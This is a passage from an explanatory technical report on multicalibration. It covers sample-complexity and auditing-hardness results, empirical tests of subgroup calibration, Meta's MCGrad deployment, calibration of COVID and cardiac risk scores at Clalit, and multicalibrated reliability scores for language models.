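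Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, show that this weaker guarantee needs about 1/ε^(5/2) + (log N)/ε² examples if the predictor may be randomized. It needs fewer examples because the predictor rounds at random. If the available scores include 0.3 and 0.4, a patient whose estimated risk is 0.34 gets 0.3 with 60% probability and 0.4 with 40% probability. The expected score is still 0.34, so rounding does not change any group's expected average. If the K available scores are spaced suitably, the errors that rounding adds to overall calibration also largely cancel between neighbouring scores, leaving an error of about 1/K² instead of 1/K. The predictor then needs only about 1/√ε scores instead of 1/ε, which at ε = 0.01 is ten instead of a hundred.

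A deterministic predictor can't round in this way, and here, unlike in multicalibration, it needs more data than a randomized one. Lu and colleagues prove that deterministic predictors need about (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) + (log N)/ε² examples. For ε = 0.01 and 3.5 billion groups, the formulas give about 320,000 examples for a randomized predictor, 820,000 for a deterministic one, and 1.2 million for full multicalibration. The deterministic method may also take exponential time.

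Omniprediction, in which one predictor serves many loss functions, needs even fewer examples. Noarov and Roth construct a deterministic omnipredictor from about (log M)/ε² examples, where M is the number of statistical tests derived from the loss functions and benchmark rules. An institution that only wants good decisions as the losses from different errors change can therefore avoid a sample size that grows as 1/ε³, but it would give up the assurance that a score of 0.3 means the same thing in every group.

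Predicting more than an average takes more examples. A hospital planning its beds may want to know a patient's expected length of stay, how much the stay could vary, and how likely it is to be unusually long. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that k linked quantities of this kind require about 1/ε^(k+2) examples. The rough calculation from the start still applies, with K^k combinations of scores instead of K. At ε = 0.1, the number of examples needed rises from 1,000 for the mean to 100,000 for the mean, variance and skewness together.

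Predicting the variance alone would not avoid this requirement, because calibrated variance predictions are sometimes impossible. Suppose half of patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance is zero within each type but 0.25 across all patients, so no variance prediction can be right for both types and for the whole population. Predicting the mean as well solves the problem, because the two types then get different predictions.

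The table gives the cost of learning a predictor with each guarantee, again without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Examples | Computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | One average | *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* |
| Multicalibration, N groups listed | 1/ε³ + (log N)/ε² | Grows with N | Noarov and Roth |
| Multicalibration, ERM oracle | d/ε³ | d/ε⁶ oracle calls | Okoroafor |
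| Swap multicalibration, class listed | d/ε³ | Exponential in d | Okoroafor |
| Swap multicalibration, ERM oracle | d/ε⁴ | d/ε⁷ oracle calls | Okoroafor |
| Sequential multicalibration | 1/ε³ forecasts | Grows with N | *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^(5/2) + (log N)/ε² | Efficient | Lu and colleagues |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) + (log N)/ε² | Can be exponential | Lu and colleagues |
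| Omniprediction, M tests | (log M)/ε² | Oracle calls suffice for some randomized versions | Noarov and Roth; Okoroafor |

### Measuring the error of somebody else's predictor

A regulator or a buyer may want to measure the multicalibration error of a predictor that another organisation trained. Data are not the main obstacle, since Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² examples are enough for a predictor with m different scores. For d = 100, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 11,000 examples.

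The computation can be much harder. The auditor has to find the worst group and the worst pattern of signs together, and the direct method calls the oracle once for each of the 2^m patterns. Under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, Okoroafor proves that no efficient method works in general, even for classes where one oracle call is fast. The proof translates the maximum cut problem from the previous section into an audit. Each node of the network becomes a score, and each link becomes three patients. Choosing a sign for each score splits the nodes into two sets, and the worst group for those signs picks out the links between the two sets. An efficient method for computing the error, or even for approximating it closely enough, could therefore be used to approximate the largest cut, which is NP-hard beyond a certain accuracy.

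Learning a good predictor is feasible even though measuring a predictor's error is not, because a developer can choose which predictor to produce, while auditors must work with whatever predictor they are given. Okoroafor's learning algorithm tests only its fixed sign patterns and collects enough extra data to allow for the patterns it leaves out. The resulting predictor's error is provably small, although nobody has computed its exact value. An auditor who did not see the training can't rely on that proof.

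Auditing is equivalent to learning for the fairness conditions that Kearns and colleagues studied. This equivalence does not hold for multicalibration, because multicalibration error sums absolute values over many scores, while their audit compares one rate per group.

An auditor can still use the Hadamard patterns to get a rough estimate of the error with fewer than 4m oracle calls, but the estimate may be too low by a factor of up to √m. For a predictor with 100 scores, a measured error of 0.005 could mean a true error as high as 0.05, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor could also round the scores to ten values and try all 1,024 patterns, but this would measure the rounded predictor's error, not the original's.

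Requiring the swap version removes the computational problem. Since each score has its own worst group, the auditor can check each score separately with two oracle calls. This takes more data, about md/ε² examples, or 100,000 in the example above. A small swap error also proves that the ordinary error is small, because the swap error is always at least as large.

A large swap error is harder to interpret. For example, a predictor might give each of ten scores to 10% of patients, split equally between two types. At every score, one type returns at a rate 0.25 above the score and the other at a rate 0.25 below it. The class contains the whole population and ten groups, each made up of the higher-risk patients at one score. Each of these ten groups holds 5% of the population, so the ordinary error is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The swap error adds up the errors of all ten groups and comes to 0.125.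 A regulator who used the swap error to enforce a limit on the ordinary error could wrongly reject this predictor. But the larger figure reflects that half of all patients have scores that are 0.25 too low.

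## Testing whether ordinary training already calibrates subgroups

Multicalibration takes extra data and computation, which is worthwhile only if ordinary training leaves errors for it to correct. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They found that models with good overall calibration were usually fairly well calibrated on named groups too. Explicit correction helped little on most tables of personal data, but more on images and text. Their largest models had about 90 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

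The researchers used nine datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Five were tables with between 11,000 and 196,000 rows, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgage applications and medical visits. Two contained images (celebrity faces and tissue samples) and two contained text (online comments and Amazon reviews). For the tables, the researchers used small neural networks, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes. For images and text, they used larger networks.

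Each dataset had 9 to 18 overlapping groups, none smaller than 0.5% of the data. In the tabular datasets, features such as sex, age and education defined the groups. In the text datasets, the groups depended on what the text mentioned. In the image datasets, they depended on information the model did not see, such as which hospital a tissue sample came from.

The researchers trained on 60% of the data, chose settings on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. They held back part of the training data for correction, trying nine shares from 0 to 100% for tables, and 0, 20% or 40% for images and text. They then compared uncorrected models with three kinds of correction:

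- the find-and-correct algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues;
- a family of game-based algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao;
- standard recalibration methods that ignore groups, such as *isotonic regression*, which adjusts scores to match observed outcome rates without ever reversing the order of two people's scores.

### When correction helped

The table shows some of the results. The error is the worst group's calibration error, measured with a smoothed metric that does not depend on bins.

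| Dataset and model | Error, uncorrected | Error, find-and-correct | Error, isotonic | Accuracy, uncorrected → find-and-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 86.4% → 83.5% |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 71.4% → 83.5% |
| Income, neural network | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 81.2% → 61.5% |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.066 | 77.9% → 78.3% |
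| Mortgages, logistic regression | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 82.7% → 83.0% |
| Tissue samples, vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 96.5% → 97.8% |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 94.5% → 93.4% |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 91.5% → 91.5% |
| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 86.7% → 84.8% |

Correction helped most when the original scores were poor, as with naive Bayes. It did nothing useful for the neural networks on medical visits and income. Hansen and colleagues report a gain of 0 to 0.01 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression on three of the tables, including income, and 0.03 to 0.05 on mortgages. However, their results also show a larger gain for logistic regression on income, where the worst-group error fell by 0.026, from 0.063 to 0.037.

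The drop in accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5% on income is probably due more to how the researchers chose settings than to the algorithm. Five of the six model types had almost identical results after correction. This suggests that the chosen setting gave all the training data to the correction step, which then started from a score of 0.5 for everyone. The researchers chose settings by worst-group calibration alone, and a nearly uninformative predictor can do well on that measure. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 59% of the time. The game-based method had 81.0% accuracy on the same task, with a worst-group error of 0.055.

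Isotonic regression lowered the worst-group error in four of the six experiments on images and text, and on online comments it beat both multicalibration algorithms. It can help groups without information about them because a model is often overconfident in the same way across groups, so one adjustment improves many of them. Temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by a single factor, works for the same reason. In one comparison in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), it cut the average multicalibration error from 0.0106 to 0.0041, while a multicalibration algorithm reached 0.0070.

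However, these methods can't separate people who have the same score. If the hospital from the first section gives every patient 0.4, isotonic regression leaves them all at 0.4. Methods that ignore groups also did much worse than find-and-correct for logistic regression on mortgages, where isotonic regression only reduced the error to 0.087.

### Why holding back data can cost more than it gains

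A flexible network may fit its training data so closely that its errors there almost disappear. The correction step then needs fresh data to find the errors that remain, and the model can't learn from the cases held back for that step.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and fits a linear model with 200 parameters. Even with perfect knowledge of the return rates, the squared error would be about 0.2, because outcomes are partly random. By a standard approximation, estimating the parameters adds 200 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.004. If the hospital holds back 4,000 patients and trains on the other 6,000, the added error rises by about 0.0027, to 0.0067.

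Suppose the scores are too low by 0.1 for a group with 5% of the patients. Correcting them lowers the squared error by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005, minus a small amount for noise in the correction. The hospital would need to find about six separate errors of this size to make up for the lost training data.

The correction still helps the group itself, because its 200 members in the held-back data are enough to estimate the shift to within about 0.03, which removes most of the 0.1 error. The hospital therefore has to choose between overall accuracy and the worst group's calibration. Hansen and colleagues found the same trade-off for neural networks on the mortgage data, where improving worst-group calibration lowered accuracy by about 2%.

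If the group's error were 0.03, the noise would be as large as the error. Multicalibration also divides each group by score, so with ten equally common scores, each slice of this group has only 20 held-back patients and the noise rises to 0.1. This helps explain why models that were already well calibrated gained so little, especially on small datasets.

### When minimising the loss is enough

Theory also suggests that correction should help little. Fixing a group's scores lowers the squared error, so a model with the lowest possible squared error should have no group left to fix. But this argument works only if training could have produced the corrected model. A logistic regression with an added rule such as "if the patient is young and the score is 0.4, add 0.2" is no longer a logistic regression. That may be why logistic regression gained more from correction than neural networks did on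 income.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that the argument works for most sizes of neural network. They consider predictors with n nodes, and groups that a network with k nodes can pick out from a person's features and score. The proof has three steps:

1. If such a group reveals a population-weighted error of β, a suitable correction lowers the squared error by at least β².
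2. A network with n + k + 2 nodes can include the correction. It uses n nodes for the old score, k to identify the group and two to keep the result between 0 and 1.
3. A large error in the best n-node network therefore means that slightly larger networks can do noticeably better. Since the squared error lies between 0 and 1, this can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

A network whose squared error is within ε of the best for its size has a multicalibration error of at most √(α + ε), for all but at most (k + 2)/α "unlucky" sizes. The network does not have to be large enough to represent the true probabilities. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, a common training loss.

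The hospital example illustrates an unlucky size if we measure size by the number of attributes a model may use instead of the number of nodes. The best model with one attribute predicts 0.4 for everyone. A test that adds the errors for young urban and old rural patients, and subtracts the errors for everyone else, gives an average of 0.2 per patient. Allowing a second attribute lowers the squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. Błasiok and colleagues also show that adding a small penalty for size to the loss avoids the unlucky sizes.

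The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Suppose we want an error of at most 0.01 for groups that a 100-node network can identify, and split the allowance equally between α and ε. Training must then get within 0.00005 of the lowest squared error possible for the trained network's size, and there could be about two million unlucky sizes. Even then, the guarantee would be weak for small groups.

Nobody can normally check how close a trained network is to the best one of its size. The theorem assumes unlimited data and computation, and it does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. It also covers only groups that can be identified from the network's inputs. The image experiments used groups based on information the network lacked, so some of the gains may have come from giving the correction step that information.

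The theory is most relevant to models that see each training example only once, as many large language models do. Such a model can't lower its loss by memorising examples, so steps that reduce the training loss should also reduce the loss on new data. If a simple rule can find a badly calibrated group, correcting the model's predictions for that group would lower the loss further. But Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that ordinary training is enough to make a model fair.

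Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, reply that ordinary training is often not enough. They tested about 50 groups on each of three census tasks, as well as images and text. But their uncorrected census models were linear, so those results do not contradict the theorem about neural networks. The choice of features also matters. In experiments in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), a simple group-by-group correction improved little on a linear model that already used the group features.

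### Correcting scores without repeated rounding

The algorithms themselves may also partly explain the weak results for correction. Hansen and colleagues found that the best settings varied widely between datasets and models, and that many settings gave no improvement. Trying all the settings for one model took one to two hours with 100,000 held-back examples. Repeatedly rounding scores into bins is one likely cause of the weak results.

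Jin and colleagues avoid this by training an ensemble of small decision trees that split on the current score and group membership. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, published in September 2026, analyses a related method that *MCGrad* (2025) introduced. In each round, a learning algorithm receives the original features plus the previous round's score, and produces new scores with a lower squared error. The process stops when the improvement becomes too small, and the method rounds the scores into bins only after that. A developer can therefore try different numbers of bins without repeating the training.

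The guarantee depends on what a single round can change. If each round has to shift all of a group's scores together, the result is multiaccurate. If a round can shift only the group's scores within a chosen interval, the rounded result is multicalibrated. Letting each round raise scores in some intervals and lower them in others gives the same guarantee much faster. For an error of 0.1 and 20 bins, the paper's upper bound drops from 160,000 rounds to 400.

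The final rounding is necessary. If true rates fluctuate around a smooth trend, a model can follow the trend closely and still be wrong at almost every exact score. Rounding combines neighbouring scores, so these errors cancel.

The new method does not remove the need for extra data that comes with using bins. Its learning algorithm chooses from a richer set of changes, which takes more data to do reliably, and the paper's bound is not necessarily better than the roughly 1/ε⁴ examples that standard correction methods need. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show whether the method would have improved the neural networks that gained nothing in 2024. Meta's production tests of *MCGrad*, covered in the next section, provide some evidence on whether it works in practice.

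### Groups that nobody tried

The 2024 experiment covered 126 groups across all nine datasets. Only about a dozen of these groups, such as Black women or married people under 30, combined two attributes, and all of those were in the income and credit datasets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the intersections that motivated multicalibration. The hospital's constant score, for example, would pass a test that checked only single attributes.

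Even for named groups, the test could miss modest errors. The smallest group in the credit data, married people over 60, had 225 members, so about 45 would be in the test set. With so few people, even a perfect model would typically have a gap of about 0.05 between the average score and the observed rate. The neural network's worst-group error on that dataset was 0.061, which left little room for any method to show an improvement.

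A developer who cares about a short list of large groups can reasonably measure calibration on each, try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if errors remain. Unlisted groups require a search, and Okoroafor's hardness result means that no efficient method can always measure the worst error across a whole class. Because these errors are linked to loss, one practical check is to give a learning algorithm the features and current scores and see whether it can lower the squared error on new data. If it can, the scores still contain errors that a rule can find. If it can't, that is reassuring only about groups the algorithm can find and errors large enough to show up in the available data.

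## Deployment at Meta without a list of groups

MCGrad, which researchers at Meta released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses a learning algorithm to look for improvements to a model's current scores and applies any it finds as corrections. It identifies the groups itself, so nobody has to list them.

The researchers name three reasons why companies hardly used multicalibration. Engineers had to specify the groups by hand, and many did not know which ones to choose. The methods became slower as the number of groups grew. A correction could also make the model's predictions worse overall, which engineers would not accept. Barlow and Titherington (2026) explain in *Beyond average* that an engineer has to write an exact rule, such as "adults in the US", rather than just name a feature such as age, and may have to rewrite the rule when laws or policies change.

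### How the trees find groups

An MCGrad user supplies a model's scores, the true outcomes and a set of features. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Add the current score to each case's features.
2. Fit a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error that the trees before it left. This is called gradient boosting. Add the trees' corrections to the scores.
3. Multiply all the scores by one constant, chosen to lower the loss.
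4. Measure the loss on validation data that the trees did not see. If it fell, start another round with the new scores. If not, go back to the previous scores and stop.

The additions and multiplications use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so the resulting probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and gives the same correction to every case that ends up in the same "leaf". Suppose the questions are whether a patient is young, whether the patient is urban, whether the score is above 0.35, and whether it is below 0.45. The leaf for patients who meet all four conditions combines a group with a score interval, like the slices that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm corrects, but in MCGrad the software chooses the questions and cutoffs. By default, MCGrad's trees have at most five leaves, so each tree has at most four questions. If two of them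 mark out a score interval, two are left to define the group.

One round is often not enough, because its trees are fitted using only the old scores and can't detect errors at the new ones. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient, whose return rates differ from those in the earlier example, and everyone starts with a score of 0.45, the overall rate. For simplicity, each tree makes only one split and is fitted to minimise squared error.

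| Patients | True rate | Starting score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young rural | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Young urban | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Old rural | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Old urban | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

After the first round, the average score is right for young, old, rural and urban patients, so one-question trees about age or place have nothing left to correct. But of the patients who now have a score of 0.45, only 40% return. In the second round, a tree can split patients by their new score, which removes the remaining errors.

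Meta's researchers tested a version of MCGrad that stopped after one round. Its multicalibration error was more than twice that of the full algorithm on six of 11 datasets. The difference was largest where the full algorithm had run for the most rounds, up to 35.

### Safeguards against overfitting

Each tree applies only about 3% of the correction it calculates, which is a common way to avoid fitting noise. A round has 94 trees by default. If only 20 of them address a particular error, they remove less than half of it. Rescaling partly makes up for this by stretching all the scores at once, so the algorithm needs fewer rounds. For example, a constant of 1.1 moves a score of 0.8 to 0.82 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Without rescaling, the multicalibration error was only 9% worse on average.

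MCGrad also restricts how small a leaf can be. Each leaf needs at least 160 training cases, and the sum of p(1 − p) over those cases must be at least 20, where p is the current score. At a score of 0.5, 160 cases are enough, but at 0.01 a leaf needs about 2,000. Without this rule, a leaf of 200 cases in which the outcome happened not to occur could push their scores close to zero. But the rule also means that a group with 100 training cases can never have a leaf of its own, and neither can a group of 1,000 if the outcome is very rare.

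Early stopping, the fourth step, is meant to ensure that MCGrad does not harm the original model. If even the first round fails to lower the validation loss, the user gets the original scores back. This protects only the average loss, so a round that helps most people but makes the scores worse for a small group can still pass. The researchers also warn that the safeguard may fail if the population changes after training.

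### What the theory proves

If a round finds the best possible combination of trees, the new scores contain no errors that the trees could detect using the old scores. If the round also barely changes the scores, the trees could detect few errors using the new scores. Meta's original analysis included a bound based on this idea but did not prove that the changes shrink.

Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, prove that they do. Most of these researchers also worked on MCGrad. After T rounds, the smallest change so far is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. Their bound on the multicalibration error has the form

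error on the training data ≤ A × (change in the scores) + B × √(shortfall).

The shortfall is the difference between the loss the round's trees reached and the lowest loss any combination of trees could have reached in that round. Running more rounds does not shrink this second term.

Whether the shortfall is small depends on how the software builds trees. The theory treats every possible tree as an item on a list, but the software builds a tree one question at a time, each time picking the question that helps most immediately. In the first section's hospital, where everyone had a score of 0.4, asking only about age does not help, and neither does asking only about place, so only chance patterns in the data would lead the software to pick either question. If there are many other features, it may never pick both in the same tree. The scores could then stop changing while still wrong by 0.2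 for every patient, even though a tree with two questions could correct them all.

The guarantee for new cases is narrower still. Haimovich and colleagues bound the error by roughly the sixth root of p/n, where p is the number of possible trees and n is the number of training cases. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data, though they do not claim that the bound is the best possible. The proof assumes that corrections change smoothly with the score, but a tree's corrections jump at each cutoff. The proof also leaves out rescaling, so it does not cover MCGrad as Meta uses it.

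Their experiments on five datasets show why early stopping matters. The error on the training data kept falling over 20 rounds. With the standard version of the algorithm, the error on new data was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. On the smaller datasets, the error on new data then rose by up to a third.

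### Results on public data

Meta's researchers compared MCGrad with three other methods on 11 public datasets about census responses, banking, mortgages and medical visits. The datasets had between 11,000 and 3.2 million rows each. They measured the largest gap between predictions and outcomes over all groups and score intervals, relative to the gap that chance would typically produce in a group of that size. They did this for a short list of fewer than 15 groups per dataset and for a large set of groups that a program generated by combining features.

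| Method | Average reduction in error, generated groups | Average reduction in error, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' tree ensemble | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The results for generated groups overstate MCGrad's advantage, because the tree ensemble and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm received only the short lists, which did not include those groups. On the listed groups, MCGrad was only slightly better on average than the tree ensemble and had the lowest error on five of the 11 datasets, although it achieved this without being given the list.

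Choosing the features also chooses the groups. When the researchers gave MCGrad features that described only the listed groups, its error on those groups was lower on nine of the 11 datasets. But this version did little for many of the generated groups. On data about whether people had moved house, it left the worst error across the generated groups slightly higher than before any correction, while ordinary MCGrad reduced that error by almost 90%.

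MCGrad's speed does not depend on the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, it made a prediction in about 20 microseconds, compared with about 1,300 for the tree ensemble and 5,000 for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm.

MCGrad also improved the predictions overall, reducing the average log loss (the cross-entropy loss from the previous section) by 10.4%. Some of this gain may have come from using a more flexible model rather than from multicalibration. The original model was always a logistic regression, while MCGrad's trees use all the features and can learn patterns that a linear model misses, including patterns unrelated to neglected groups. The researchers did not compare MCGrad with boosted trees trained directly on each task, which would have shown how much the added flexibility contributed.

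### Results in production

Meta has built MCGrad into two of its platforms for training models. According to Barlow and Titherington, it makes more than a million predictions a second, and the researchers believe this is the largest deployment of multicalibration anywhere.

On one platform, Looper, the researchers ran live A/B tests of MCGrad on 27 boosted-tree models. The existing versions used Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to adjust all the scores and ignores the other features. The MCGrad version did significantly better on 24 of the 27, judged by the metric each model's owners had chosen, and Meta replaced the existing versions of those models.

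Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, but MCGrad can change it. The researchers measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which is higher when a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. It improved on 24 models and did not change significantly on the other three. Exact figures are available for four models, whose gains ranged from 1.4% to 33.4%. These improvements show that the trees found useful patterns the original models had missed, but not that the patterns concerned groups of people whom the models had served badly.

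On the second platform, the researchers evaluated production models with and without MCGrad on test data, in two separate periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | 120 | 65 |
| Log loss improved | 88.7% of models | 80.3% |
| PRAUC improved | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Overall calibration improved | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Median change in PRAUC | +0.32% | +0.06% |
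| Median change in calibration error | −53.83% | −58.19% |

MCGrad usually helped, but for a typical model it improved predictive performance only slightly. Calibration improved much more. Some models got worse. In the second period, calibration error rose by at least 26% for about a tenth of models. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and mainly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations.

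None of these production figures measures calibration within groups, and the calibration error in the table is for all cases together. The evidence that MCGrad corrects predictions within groups comes from the public datasets. Meta's results are evidence that it works at scale, but Meta has not published what outsiders would need to check which groups gained. Better predictions also need not benefit the people they are about. For example, a company gains from predicting more accurately who will click on an advertisement, but this may not help the user.

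Meta's researchers argue that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression was often competitive and that correction could reduce accuracy. The results on public datasets are weak evidence of a contradiction, since Hansen and colleagues also found that logistic regression could gain from correction. The production results are stronger evidence because those models were already in use and many still improved. But they don't include figures for each group, so they can't show whether ordinary training had left subgroups badly calibrated.

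MCGrad handles only yes-or-no outcomes. Its developers did not test it on text or images, but other researchers have since applied it to language models that judge answers.

### Earlier use in medicine

Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population, had used a simpler correction since March 2020. It needed to predict who would die if they caught COVID-19, but had no records of patients with the disease. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) describe in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* how they trained a model to predict severe respiratory infections, then adjusted its scores until the average for each age group and each sex was within one percentage point of a target. The targets came from death rates in China, adjusted for differences between the two populations. This is multiaccuracy rather than full multicalibration, because it corrects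 only group averages. The researchers also wanted to use death rates for people with particular chronic illnesses, but doubted the quality of the data.

Here the scores affected decisions about particular people. Clalit phoned members whose risk was at least 10% and urged them to keep their distance from others. It also used the scores to help decide whom to test first. Doctors who planned to treat a patient outside hospital had to reconsider admission if the patient's risk was at least 10%.

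Barda and colleagues later checked the scores against 4,179 patients, of whom 143 died. The original scores had been much too low, and the correction brought them closer to the actual death rates. A 5% cutoff selected 15% of the patients and included 88% of those who died. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's criteria included 98% of those who died but selected 40% of the patients. The study did not measure whether the calls or the hospital decisions saved lives.

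A second study at Clalit, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021), tested many more intersections. It applied two established scores, one for heart disease and one for bone fractures, to more than a million patients each, and defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly for many of the groups. In preliminary results for the heart score, the ratio of actual to predicted cases, which would ideally be 1, was above 1.49 in a fifth of the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth. After correction, the middle three fifths of groups had ratios between 0.97 and 1.07.

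In the published results, the correction reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. The study used past records and was not a deployment. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, it also left out groups with fewer than 5,000 members and tested the correction only on other Clalit patients.

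MCGrad's safeguards may fail when the population changes, and later work studied that situation. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, corrected models on one population and tested them on another. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated a change caused by migration. On average, the correction still reduced the groups' mean calibration error by 71.8% in the new populations.

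## Correcting language-model judges and reliability scores

Clalit's records listed each patient's age and sex, but a language model's answer is only text, so researchers have to turn it into features that a rule can use before they can correct scores for groups of answers. They have tried this with reliability scores, which estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, and with judges' scores, which estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another.

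Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) studied reliability scores in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They point out that a model could be overconfident when it cites academic papers and underconfident about US state capitals, and still be calibrated overall. To find such groups, they put together prompts with similar *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They also asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics, and grouped prompts by the answers.

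The four models tested have at most 13 billion parameters and are long out of date. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the groups added little. A simple rescaling that ignored them lowered the squared error of the scores from 0.305 to 0.228, and the best group-based correction lowered it to 0.224.

Groups mattered more in Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024). They had two small models, also now outdated, write biographies of 8,541 people, and they then split each biography into separate claims. One of their scores for a claim was the share of repeated attempts in which the model made the same claim. They formed 77 overlapping groups from the people's attributes, used singly or in pairs.

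After ordinary Platt scaling, one model's scores had a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.015 overall and 0.24 in the worst group. When Liu and Wu added the groups to the Platt scaling regression, the worst group's error fell to 0.08. This method corrects only each group's average, yet it did better than an iterative multicalibration algorithm.

### Groups based on visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, used this text to define groups. Their experiment, published in October 2026, had five steps:

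1. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reasoned about each question and answered it.
2. In a separate request, the same model saw the question and the answer, without the reasoning, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" was the initial score.
3. Software sorted the questions into overlapping topic groups, between 27 and 42 for each benchmark.
4. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. For example, did the reasoning express uncertainty, take two different answers seriously, retract an earlier claim, or check a step independently? Each question defined a group.
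5. A version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' find-and-correct algorithm adjusted the scores, using the topic groups, the reasoning groups or both.

The researchers tested the scores on questions they had not used for the correction. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice benchmarks, and TriviaQA and PopQA require short factual answers. The table gives squared errors, except in its first and last rows.

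| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 83% | 75% | 62% | 21% |
| That share as the score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Initial scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall calibration only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
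| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the squared error on every benchmark, by 4.5% to 15.0%. Overall calibration lowered it more, but on the two multiple-choice benchmarks it did hardly better than giving every answer the same score. On those two benchmarks, the model's verdicts on its own answers therefore contained little usable information once calibrated, and nearly all of the improvement over a constant score came from the groups.

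Scores can closely match accuracy across a topic but still be wrong for groups of answers within it. Among MMLU answers on computer security with corrected scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the reasoning had seriously considered several possible answers, the average score was 75.6% and only 50.0% were correct. For the rest, the average score was 76.4% and 90.6% were correct.

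The researchers picked this example as an illustration, and it has only about 34 answers in the less accurate group and 53 in the other. The gap is too large to be pure chance, but its exact size is unreliable. The benchmark results are better evidence because each is based on roughly 3,000 to 4,000 answers.

After overall calibration, high scores in many topics were typically too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. Correcting the reasoning groups alone therefore improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm had no information about which topic each question belonged to. On MMLU, the worst topic's squared calibration error fell from 0.061 to 0.029, about as low as with the topic groups. On PopQA, it fell from 0.436 to 0.192, compared with 0.090 with the topic groups. A developer who needs reliable scores on a particular topic, such as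 medicine, should still include that topic as a group.

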